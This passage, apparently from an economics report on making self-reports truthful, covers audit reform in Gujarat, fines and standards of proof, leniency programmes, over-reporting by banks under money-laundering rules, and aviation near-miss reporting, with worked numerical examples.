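Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. They found that 56% of readings were within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Under the reform, that share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

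The false readings bunched just below the limit. The table shows what share of readings for particulates, a common air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The back-checks under the usual system found 59% of particulate readings above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Without this comparison, bunching would not have proved falsification, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just below the limit than to document how clean a plant was.

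This differs from the car example, in which falsification is harder the further the true reading is from the threshold. For an auditor, inventing a figure is about as easy when the plant is extremely dirty as when it is slightly dirty. A stricter limit would probably just have led auditors to invent lower figures. The reform instead changed auditors' incentives. Random assignment and central payment meant that a favourable report no longer helped an auditor get or keep a client, and back-checks made a false report riskier.

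Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining it.

Plants also polluted less under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers measured emissions directly about six months after the last audits, including at plants that had filed no audit report. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings are real.

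The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. The effective threshold for the harshest penalties was therefore far above the legal one, and a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

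The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because all the treated plants received the same package. Only pay for accuracy began later, and when it started, reported pollution under the reform rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but its timing was not random, so something else could have changed at the same moment. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks help, because auditors under the usual system reported more accurately after a recent one.

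Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not randomly assigned. The argument is plausible, so a regulator that copied only one part could not count on the same results. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

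## Penalties for false or missing reports

The back-checks in Gujarat gave auditors something to lose if they reported a false reading. A fine can do the same for a company that reports on itself, if the fine is large enough given the company's chance of being caught.

Suppose a chemical plant has had a leak that nobody outside it knows about, and the law requires plants to report leaks. Reporting costs the plant r, because customers leave and the regulator charges it for the leak. If the plant says nothing, or reports that there was no leak, the regulator audits it with probability a. The audit exposes the leak with probability d, and the plant then pays a fine F. Reporting is at least as good as concealment if

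r ≤ a × d × F.

This is the truthfulness condition for penalties. Suppose r, the amount a plant avoids paying by concealing, is $20 million, the regulator audits half of all plants, and every audit of a concealing plant exposes it. A fine of $40 million is then just enough to deter concealment. If the regulator audits only one plant in twenty, the fine has to be $400 million. The condition assumes that an exposed plant pays only the fine. If it also had to pay the $20 million it had tried to avoid, a fine of $20 million would be enough when half of all plants are audited.

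### Charging those who report

The regulator sets part of r, since it decides what to charge a plant that admits to a leak. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis of this choice. It proposes charging those who report about as much as those who stay silent can expect to pay.

Suppose nobody reports leaks at first. The fine is $40 million and the regulator catches half of the plants that leak, so each leak costs a plant $20 million on average. The regulator then announces a charge of slightly less than $20 million for any leak a plant reports itself. A leak still costs about the same, so plants have as much reason as before to maintain their pipes, and they now have a small reason to report. If a report also costs a plant $5 million in lost customers, the regulator has to lower the charge to about $15 million.

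Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of this arrangement. The authority saves resources because it doesn't have to detect those who report, and the parties bear less risk because a certain charge replaces an uncertain one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants have leaks, and a regulator audits half of the plants that don't report. It carries out 500 audits if nobody reports and 450 if every leaking plant does. The saving is larger when the regulator knows there has been a leak but must find out which plant caused it, because a report ends the search.

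If the regulator charged nothing for reported leaks, plants would report even more readily. But a reported leak would then cost a plant only the $5 million in lost customers, so plants would spend less on preventing leaks. The regulator also has to keep auditing plants that report no leaks, because the charge is attractive only in comparison with the fine.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem in lending, where a borrower knows what its project earned and the lender can find out only through a costly audit. The payment must be the same for every result the lender doesn't audit, because otherwise the borrower would report whichever unaudited result led to the lowest payment. Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind resembles ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and if it says it earned too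 little to do so, the lender audits it and accepts less.

Suppose each borrower owes 40 and has earnings that are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Four borrowers in ten say they can't pay, and the lender audits them all. The other six gain nothing by making the same claim, because an audit would reveal what they earned.

Townsend's lender audits borrowers who say they cannot pay, while the chemical regulator audits plants that report nothing. Both audit the response that would save a dishonest party money. The lender needs no fine because it checks every such claim and its checks are never wrong. But checking every claim is expensive, and Townsend also shows that random checks can leave both sides better off.

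### Audits that make mistakes

A real audit may miss a leak or find evidence of one that never happened. Suppose each audit produces a score that measures the evidence of concealment. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for honest plants and 2 for concealers. The regulator fines every audited plant whose score is above the penalty threshold. With a higher threshold, the regulator fines fewer honest plants but also fewer concealers, so the fine has to rise to keep concealment unprofitable. In the table, r is $20 million and a is 0.5.

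| Score needed for a fine | Honest plants condemned (f) | Concealers exposed (d) | Fine needed | Expected loss of an honest plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | $108 million | $0.5 million |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | $63 million | $1.6 million |
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | $48 million | $3.8 million |

The honest plant in the last column has had no leak and so has nothing to report. It loses a × f × F on average, which is r × f / d with the smallest fine that works. The audit rate cancels out, so a regulator that audits twice as often can halve the fine, but honest plants still lose the same amount on average. A lower ratio of f to d would reduce their loss, which here means a stricter standard combined with a larger fine. But the fine shouldn't be far above the minimum, because plants would then start to report harmless events.

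A strict standard may require a larger fine than the regulator can impose, because the law caps fines or companies can't pay. With a cap of $50 million, a × d has to be at least 0.4. The 1% standard then fails even if the regulator audits every plant, because it exposes only 37% of concealers. The 5% standard works if the regulator audits at least 63% of plants. A regulator that can audit only half of them has to lower the threshold until it exposes 80% of the concealers it audits. It then condemns about 12% of the honest plants it audits, which gives an honest plant an expected loss of $3.1 million.

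As with approval tests, the regulator must be able to commit to its fines. When the truthfulness condition holds, every plant with a leak reports it, so the regulator fines only innocent plants. It must keep fining them, because otherwise plants with leaks would stop reporting.

### When courts ask who is probably guilty

A court that applies the preponderance standard fines a plant only if it probably concealed a leak. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 plants have had leaks. If all 100 reported them, the court would never find against a plant that reported nothing, so a plant could conceal a leak without being fined.

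If all 100 concealed their leaks instead, one silent plant in ten would be a concealer. The court would need evidence nine times as likely to come from a concealer as from an honest plant, which corresponds to a score of 2.10. About 46% of concealers score above that. With a fine of $63 million, a concealer would expect to lose $14.5 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of reporting, so no plant reports. With larger fines, some plants report and others conceal, and the number of concealers settles where reporting and concealing have the same expected cost.

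| Fine | Plants that conceal, out of 100 with leaks |
|---|---|
| $63 million | 100 |
| $108 million | 63 |
| $200 million | 23 |
| $500 million | 7 |

A regulator that could commit to a fixed score would need a fine of only $63 million to get all 100 reports at the 5% standard.

In his work on the burden of proof, Kaplow distinguishes a threshold for the evidence from a threshold for the probability of guilt. An evidence threshold can be fixed in advance, but the probability of guilt depends on how many people break the law, which in turn depends on the burden of proof. Kaplow shows that raising the evidence threshold can lower the probability of guilt needed for a sanction.

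To find the best threshold, Kaplow weighs the harmful acts that the prospect of a fine deters against the harmless acts it discourages. In the chemical example, an honest plant that would otherwise earn $3 million stays open under the two stricter standards but closes under the most lenient one, where it expects to pay $3.8 million in mistaken fines.

A slightly lower threshold deters a few more harmful acts and discourages a few more harmless ones. At the best threshold, the two effects balance:

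(harmful acts deterred) × (harm of each − its benefit to the offender) = (harmless acts discouraged) × (benefit of each).

Suppose a slightly lower evidence threshold would deter 10 harmful acts with a net harm of $3 million each and discourage 20 harmless ones worth $1 million each. Society would gain $30 million and lose $20 million, so the threshold should be lowered. This balance depends on the people whose decisions the change would affect, whereas the probability of guilt depends on everyone who acted. There is therefore no reason to expect the best threshold to match a fixed probability of guilt, such as 50%.

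A stricter standard of proof may also increase the number of innocent people punished, because it deters fewer people from harmless acts. If 100 people carry out a harmless act when 16% of them are wrongly fined, and 400 do so when 5% are, the number of wrongful fines rises from 16 to 20. Counting wrongful fines would make the stricter standard look worse, even though 300 more people are doing something useful.

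Kaplow finds that it is generally best to raise the sanction as far as possible and the evidence threshold with it. This keeps deterrence the same while discouraging fewer harmless acts, as in the chemical example. Kaplow assumes that fines cost society nothing and that people care only about their average loss. If the sanction can't rise, the authority can deter more harm by scrutinising more people or accepting weaker evidence. More scrutiny costs money but brings in cases that are as strong on average as before, while a lower threshold has no direct cost but adds only the weakest cases.

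Kaplow finds that an authority has reason to set a lower evidence threshold if it investigates only after seeing some harm than if it audits at random. When investigations follow harm, innocent people come under suspicion only when somebody else has done wrong, so deterring harm also reduces the number of investigations and protects the innocent.

### The case for preponderance, and for a higher standard

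In *Preponderance of Evidence*, Demougin and Fluet (2006) defend the ordinary civil standard of proof. They study people who may injure others and decide how careful to be, when the evidence about their conduct is imperfect and held by the parties. They show that the preponderance standard, together with the usual rules on admissible evidence, gives these people the strongest possible incentive to take care, even if one side has better access to the evidence and the parties distort what they present.

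Mistaken findings weaken the incentive to behave well. A careful person is still found liable with probability f, and a careless person with probability d, so being careful lowers the risk only by d − f. The next table shows this difference for the scores used earlier.

| Score needed | Innocent condemned (f) | Guilty condemned (d) | Difference (d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 68.3 points |
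| 1.20 | 11.5% | 78.8% | 67.3 points |
| 1.64 | 5.0% | 63.9% | 58.9 points |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 37.2% | 36.2 points |

The difference is largest at a score of 1.00, which is equally likely to come from a guilty or an innocent person. Kaplow argues that earlier models that seemed to support preponderance instead support setting the threshold at this score. The two rules coincide only if half of all defendants are guilty. If one in ten is guilty, a score of 1.00 leaves the probability of guilt at 10%, far below what preponderance requires. Kaplow also objects that these models leave out harmless activity that mistaken sanctions could discourage.

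*Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2013) starts from the same difference between d and f but adds the cost of punishment, such as running prisons. The difference hardly changes near its peak. Raising the required score from 1.00 to 1.20 reduces deterrence by only about 1.4%, while the share of innocent defendants convicted falls by more than a quarter and the state also punishes fewer of the guilty. Because raising the standard slightly above the peak saves money on punishment with a negligible loss of deterrence, the best standard is always above the one that minimises the sum of the two errors.

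How high the standard of proof should be depends on the cost of punishment compared with the harm from the offence. Rizzolli and Saraceno conclude that a lower standard may be justified for administrative sanctions than for criminal ones, because administrative sanctions usually cost less. Their argument doesn't depend on wrongful convictions being morally worse than wrongful acquittals, although they share that view and note that it would raise the best standard further.

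Kaplow disputes the common belief that costly punishment clearly calls for a higher standard of proof. In Rizzolli and Saraceno's model, everyone who obeys the law can be wrongly convicted, whatever the standard, whereas Kaplow's model lets people avoid that risk by staying away from the activity that creates it. A higher standard brings some of them back and deters fewer offenders, so the state may punish more people in total.

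The right model for a duty to report depends on whether honest companies can avoid the risk of mistaken fines. A water company has to keep operating, so it can't avoid the risk, and mistaken fines mainly weaken its incentive to prevent leaks. A small chemical company can leave the industry or never enter it, so Kaplow's concern that mistaken fines discourage legitimate activity matters more.

### Reports too vague to be false

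Unlike the work discussed so far, *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) lets the wording of a report affect the quality of the evidence. Sellers choose both how much to exaggerate and how vague to be. A financial adviser, for example, may call an investment "low-risk" without defining the term. Some buyers correct for the exaggeration they expect, and others believe what they hear. A consumer authority surveys buyers after the sale and fines the seller if it finds enough evidence of exaggeration. It can't punish vagueness itself, because an honest but incompetent salesperson may also be unclear.

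Suppose a seller exaggerates quality by 1 point on average and individual buyers' impressions vary around that with a standard deviation of 2. If the authority surveys 16 buyers, the average has a standard error of 0.5, so the exaggeration is two standard errors from zero. A test at the 5% standard then exposes the seller 64% of the time, as in the chemical example. If the seller is vaguer and the standard deviation doubles to 4, the chance of exposure falls to 26%. The authority would then have to survey 64 buyers to restore the original chance.

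Two things keep the seller from being as vague as possible. First, the fine rises with the estimated exaggeration, and when buyers' impressions vary more, that estimate tends to be higher for the sellers the authority catches. Second, well-informed buyers pay less attention to vague advice. Drugov and Troya-Martinez find that a stricter standard of proof makes advice both more exaggerated and vaguer, because sellers use vagueness to conceal larger exaggerations.

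This weakens the case for combining a strict standard with a large fine. In the chemical example, a stricter standard already requires a larger fine. If it also led concealers to keep worse records or write less specific reports, audits would expose fewer of them and the fine would have to be larger still. Drugov and Troya-Martinez nevertheless recommend a stricter standard when more sellers are honest, because more of those sellers would otherwise be fined by mistake. They recommend a lower standard and more thorough investigations when more buyers are credulous.

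### Choosing a test for each claim

A regulator may have several ways to check a report. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study a decision-maker who hears a claim and then chooses a test. The informant's chance of passing depends on the truth. For example, a shop offering a student discount may use an online identity check that some non-students pass.

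Suppose 90% of students and 30% of other people pass test A, while 60% of students and 40% of others pass test B. The shop could use test A and then randomly reject a third of those who pass. As with test B, 60% of students would get the discount, but only 20% of others would, instead of 40%. Test A is therefore better for checking this claim, whatever the discount is worth. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if one test is better than all others in this sense for a given claim, the decision-maker loses nothing by always using it for that claim.

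Different thresholds for the same audit often can't be ranked in this way. In the chemical example, the strict standard clears 99% of honest plants and 63% of concealers, while the 5% standard clears 95% and 36%. No random adjustment that is fair to honest plants can turn one standard into the other without clearing more concealers. Neither standard is better for every purpose, so a regulator needs to know how large a fine it can impose before choosing between them.

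A test can deter false claims even without a fine if failing it means losing something of value. Suppose a non-student values a product at 100 and the normal price is 80, so buying it honestly is worth 20. If the shop sells nothing to people who fail the student test and 40% of non-students pass, pretending to be a student is worth 0.4 × (100 − student price). The shop can therefore lower the student price to 50 before non-students gain by lying.

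Ball and Kattwinkel also assume that informants can fail a test on purpose, which limits what the decision-maker can reward. A regulator could not reserve a safety subsidy for plants that fail an inspection, because safe plants could fail deliberately to get it.

### Truthful reports with few checks

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, calculate how few checks a decision-maker needs. Their main example is an exam that students take at home. Students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the school can have some of them retake the exam under supervision. The school wants honesty to be each student's best choice regardless of what others do, and never to give an honest student less than they deserve.

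The best method uses a cut-off. Anyone who reports a score at or below the cut-off receives the cut-off as their grade, and the school doesn't check them. For higher reports,

chance of a check = (reported score − cut-off) / (reported score + penalty).

The penalty is how far below zero the school can set the grade of a student caught lying. If the cut-off is 0.6 and the lowest possible grade is zero, the school checks a third of students who report 0.9. A student who falsely reports 0.9 then has a two-thirds chance of keeping that grade, so the expected grade is 0.6, which the student could have got without lying. If the school can give students caught lying a grade of −1, it needs to check only 16% of these reports.

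This method is too generous to students below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes grades more accurate but requires more checks. Meir and colleagues prove that no other method that meets the school's conditions achieves a better trade-off for a given maximum penalty. For actual scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, checking 20% of students would keep the average error below 5% of the grade.

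They also apply the method to American incomes in 2013, treating the "grade" as the share of income a taxpayer keeps. If taxpayers caught cheating lose their full income, auditing 30% of taxpayers is enough to collect exactly what the law requires. If the government also capped the tax rate at 25%, it could reduce audits to 14.6% of taxpayers, with an average error of 0.3% of income.

The method relies on checks that never err. If an honest student can have a bad day, the school can't punish mismatches without sometimes punishing honest students. Meir and colleagues therefore require only that honest students receive, on average, at least the score they deserve. In their simplest solution, the school checks each student with a probability equal to the student's reported score. An unchecked student gets the reported score plus 0.25, and a checked student gets twice the supervised score minus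 0.75.

A student who scores 0.8 on average can expect a grade of 0.89 by reporting 0.8 but only 0.85 by reporting 1. Students at every level of ability do best by reporting truthfully, even though the school never decides whether anyone lied. But if ability is spread evenly, the school has to check half of the students, and grades are too high by 0.083 on average. An honest student who scores 0 in the supervised exam gets −0.75.

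Meir and colleagues suspect that when checks are unreliable and negative grades are not allowed, no policy beats choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone full marks. The chemical regulator has a similar problem when audits are sometimes wrong and the law caps the fine.

### Self-disclosure and leniency in practice

Under a policy adopted in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The EPA may still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

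In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under this policy if they had recently been the target of enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The truthfulness condition predicts both results, since recent enforcement makes an audit seem more likely and immunity makes reporting less risky. But regulators don't choose their targets at random, and some of the targeted facilities may have had more violations to disclose.

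In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had disclosed violations. This could tempt a company to admit something minor to keep inspectors away from something worse. However, the facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests such abuse was not the norm.

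The other programme concerns cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically granted immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member to confess, if no investigation has begun. The offer lowers r for the first to confess and raises the risk of staying silent, because another member may confess first. Suppose a cartel member would lose $100 million if exposed, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the cartel on their own. A member that stays silent then loses $10 million on average. If there is also a 30% chance that another member will confess, the average loss rises to $37 million.

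Leniency could also encourage cartels by giving their members a way to avoid heavy penalties, so theory alone can't settle its effect. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses the complete set of American cartel indictments and similar charges over 20 years. Researchers never see the cartels that escape detection, so a rise in discoveries could mean either better detection or more cartels. Miller therefore looked at how discoveries changed over time. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins, and if it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. The data fit this pattern.

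Miller fitted a model of cartel behaviour to the data and estimated that leniency reduced the rate at which cartels form by 59% and raised the rate at which the authorities detect them by 62%. The pattern of discoveries is fairly direct evidence that the programme worked, but the two percentages depend on the model's assumptions about undetected cartels. The results also come from a setting where several companies hold evidence against one another. When a company conceals a leak on its own, no other company holds such evidence, although an employee who knows about the leak could still report it.

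## Where a duty to report should begin

In the earlier examples, the chemical plant's operators knew there had been a leak. More often, a company has only some evidence that something is wrong, such as a drop in pressure that could mean a leak or a faulty gauge. The law then has to specify how much evidence triggers a duty to report. Regulators and courts apply the thresholds for approvals and penalties, but the informant applies the reporting trigger, using evidence that nobody else has seen.

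If the trigger for reporting is high, early warnings go unreported. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. A high trigger also lets companies argue that an incident falls below it. A plant that must report only leaks causing "serious injury" can decide that an injury that kept a worker in bed for three days was not serious. If the trigger is low, the regulator receives so many reports that it can't tell the serious ones from the routine ones.

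The wording of the law is only part of what determines when an informant reports. If a company is fined only when the suspected event turns out to be real, reporting pays once

probability that the event is real ≥ r / (a × d × F).

In the chemical example, where reporting costs $20 million and the regulator catches half of the plants that conceal a leak, a plant facing a $40 million fine reports only if it is certain of the leak. If the fine is $200 million, it reports once it thinks a leak is at least 20% likely. A bank, by contrast, has reason to report customers it hardly suspects, because reporting a customer to the authorities costs it little more than staff time, while fines for failing to report have reached tens of millions of dollars.

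### How a higher fine can make reports useless

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer is laundering money. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which shares them with investigators. Előd Takáts modelled this system in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), which appeared as a journal article in 2011. In the model, a bank can report a transfer or not, but can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked. The authority fines the bank for failing to report laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

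Suppose 100 of 1,000 transfers launder money. If the bank monitors them all, it flags 90 of the 100, along with 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. Half of the 180 flagged transfers launder money, compared with 10 of the other 820, or about 1.2%. The authority investigates a transfer more thoroughly the more likely it is to launder money. For simplicity, assume the authority's chance of discovering the truth equals that likelihood.

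If the bank reports only the 180 flagged transfers, the authority discovers the truth about half of them and uncovers 45 cases of laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000, the authority learns nothing from the reports. It has a 10% chance of discovering the truth about each transfer, so it uncovers 10 cases, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

The fine determines which of these happens. The table assumes that monitoring costs the bank $10 per transfer and filing a report costs $100.

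| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $3,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| $26,000 to $672,000 | Reports flagged transfers | 180 | 45 |
| Above $672,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10 |

The upper limit comes from the bank's choice about a transfer it has not flagged. Such a transfer has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if it is, the authority has a 1.2% chance of finding out, so the bank would pay the fine on about one in 6,700 of them. Once the fine exceeds 6,700 times the cost of a report, reporting everything is cheaper. Between $3,000 and $26,000, there is no stable outcome in which the bank always monitors or never does.

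Takáts calls the rise and fall in prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. The fall is sudden when there are only two levels of suspicion. If a bank had evidence that separated more levels of suspicion, it would probably lower its threshold for reporting gradually, and its reports would lose value gradually too.

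Takáts contrasts this result with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 case for making penalties as severe as possible. Becker wanted to deter criminals, but the bank is an honest informant, so an excessive fine distorts the information it provides rather than preventing a crime.

### Lower fines and a charge for reporting

The most direct remedy is to reduce the fine. A regulator that doesn't know the right level should err on the low side, because a fine that is too low at least saves the cost of monitoring and filing. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which a bank with a good reporting record faces no fines. The bank would feel less pressure to report everything, but it might also monitor less carefully until the period ended.

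The fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by 50%, the authority investigates 50% more intensively, including transfers that the bank did not report. The bank is then more likely to be caught, so the upper limit on the fine drops from $672,000 to about $448,000. A $500,000 fine, which worked before, would now lead the bank to report everything. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, however, the United States stepped up investigations and raised fines at the same time.

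The remaining remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every report makes the others less informative, but a bank has no reason to consider this unless it is charged. The fee matters most when filing is cheap. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, no fine would work in this example, because any fine large enough to make monitoring worthwhile would also make it worthwhile to report everything. A fee of $1 per report would solve the problem. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so the fee would change their incentives without making the industry poorer.

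### Reporting by banks in practice

Takáts finds that the American record up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and other deposit-takers increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by institutions that reported conduct whether or not it was suspicious.

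The data cover only a few years, and the argument assumes that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed about the same. Prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes after 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, because more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes its upper limit, but it shows that a rise in filings alone doesn't prove that banks are crying wolf.

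American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 2004, when fewer kinds of business had to file, the total was under 700,000. About 20,000 of the 2025 reports, or 0.4%, named subjects of five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. Other agencies use the reports too. IRS criminal investigators opened 11.7% of their cases because of a report under the same laws, usually a suspicious activity report, but in 88.6% of their cases the main subject appeared in at least one such report.

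These figures suggest that investigators use the reports mainly as an archive, which they search for people they already suspect. In Takáts's model, the authority needs reports to decide where to look, so excess reports do more damage than they would in a searchable database. The model better fits a regulator that must respond quickly to each new report.

The government has begun to discourage low-value reports. A Treasury official announcing new guidance in October 2025 said that reports should help investigators without "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025). Cash transactions above $10,000 require a separate report, and banks had often treated amounts just below that as suspicious. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that, under the guidance, such an amount is not enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The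 bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect something unlawful. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, banks also need not document a decision not to file. This saves banks work when they don't file, but it leaves examiners with less evidence of whether the bank considered the matter.

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect and report everything. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before any significant enforcement action, which may ease the fear of fines from several authorities at once that Takáts describes.

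The Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds for reports and credit for banks that have known a customer for a long time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Banks now report most suspected violations starting at $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the type of violation and whether they can identify a suspect. Higher thresholds would reduce the number of reports but exclude small transfers, however suspicious. The length of a relationship seems a better guide, if long-standing customers are less likely to launder money.

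### Protected reports in aviation

The Dulles crash led aviation authorities to look for a way to learn about near misses. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, accepts voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations, funds the system, but NASA runs it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days escapes a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

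Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude. The FAA has a 10% chance of noticing, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. The immunity is then worth $2,000 on average, far more than the value of the time it takes to write a report. Unlike the chemical plant, the pilot gains by reporting, so the system works without auditing pilots who stay silent.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before passing reports on, unless they concern crimes or accidents. This commits the FAA to leniency more firmly than a promise would, because it can't punish reporters whose identity it doesn't know.

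The European Union protects people who report and also makes some reports mandatory. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain events within 72 hours, and lets them report other events voluntarily. It is based on "just culture", the principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations. Subject to national criminal law, authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report. A European pilot is therefore no worse off for reporting, but may gain nothing from it, which is one reason to make reporting a duty as well.

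Both systems rely on an interest that pilots and regulators share. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain because of a confusing chart wants someone to correct the chart, and has little reason to mislead the people who can do it. In the theory of cheap talk, such a report is credible because both sides want the same decision. The owner of a leaking plant, by contrast, may lose money if the regulator learns from the leak, because the regulator may conclude that the plant needs new pipes.

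Immunity weakens deterrence. The pilot who can avoid a $2,000 expected penalty by reporting a mistake has that much less reason to prevent it. This matters little in a cockpit, because a careless pilot may die in a crash. At the chemical plant, where most of the harm falls on neighbours, the expected penalty may be the main reason to maintain the pipes. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore charge the plant for a leak it reports, whereas the aviation systems usually charge nothing for an honest mistake.

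Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. If reports of altitude errors double, pilots may be making more errors, or they may just be more willing to report them.

### What can set off the duty

Laws define reporting triggers in several ways, which differ in how easily an informant can deny that the duty applied.

| Trigger | Example | How an informant can argue its way out | How the recipient can check |
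|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | A leak injures someone | Dispute the cause or the severity | Hospital records, victims, the press |
| Suspicion | A bank suspects laundering | Claim that it suspected nothing | Review the files and ask what a careful bank would have noticed |
| Listed event | A cash deposit above $10,000 | Claim that the event falls just outside the list | Compare reports with account records or automatic logs |
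| Near miss | Two aircraft pass too close | Claim that there was never any real danger | Radar, or a report from the other crew |

Harm is the hardest trigger to hide, but a report made after harm has occurred comes too late for the first victims. Harm is a reasonable trigger when incidents are frequent and minor, because the regulator can learn from one case in time to prevent the next. For rare disasters, the duty to report has to begin before any harm occurs.

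A duty to report whatever is on a list is easier to enforce than a duty to report suspicions, because the recipient doesn't have to prove what the informant thought. But anyone who knows the list can plan around it. Takáts describes how money launderers split large cash deposits into several below $10,000. The United States therefore added suspicious activity reports in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague, so that launderers could not be sure what would trigger a report. The vagueness also leaves banks unsure what they must report, and a large fine pushes them to report too much.

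Near misses provide early warning without requiring anyone to suspect wrongdoing, but the recipient often learns of them only from the informant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) notes that definitions of an AI incident also vary in how close an event must come to causing harm. The word "close" can be as hard to apply as "suspicious". A measurable limit, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, makes a near miss a listed event and leaves less to argue about.

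### Brief notices and full reports

With a single reporting threshold, a regulator must choose between setting it high and missing early warnings, or setting it low and making serious reports harder to find among minor ones. The regulator can avoid much of this conflict by requiring a brief notice at a low threshold and a full report at a high one.

Suppose a regulator oversees plants that have 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 100 are serious. The plants have strong evidence that 50 of the events are serious, and 40 of those are. They have moderate evidence that another 150 are serious, and 45 of those are. The other 800 look harmless, but 15 are serious. As in the banking example, the regulator's chance of discovering the truth about an event equals the probability that it is serious, given what the plant has filed. A full report takes 40 hours to write and a notice takes one.

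| Design | Full reports | Notices | Hours of writing | Serious events uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trigger only | 50 | 0 | 2,000 | 36 |
| Low trigger only | 200 | 0 | 8,000 | 36 |
| Two tiers | 50 | 150 | 2,150 | 46 |

Two tiers let the regulator distinguish the 800 events that look harmless, the 150 that are moderately worrying and the 50 that are most worrying, for little more work than a high trigger alone. A single high trigger would leave the 150 mixed in with the 800, while a single low one would mix them with the 50.

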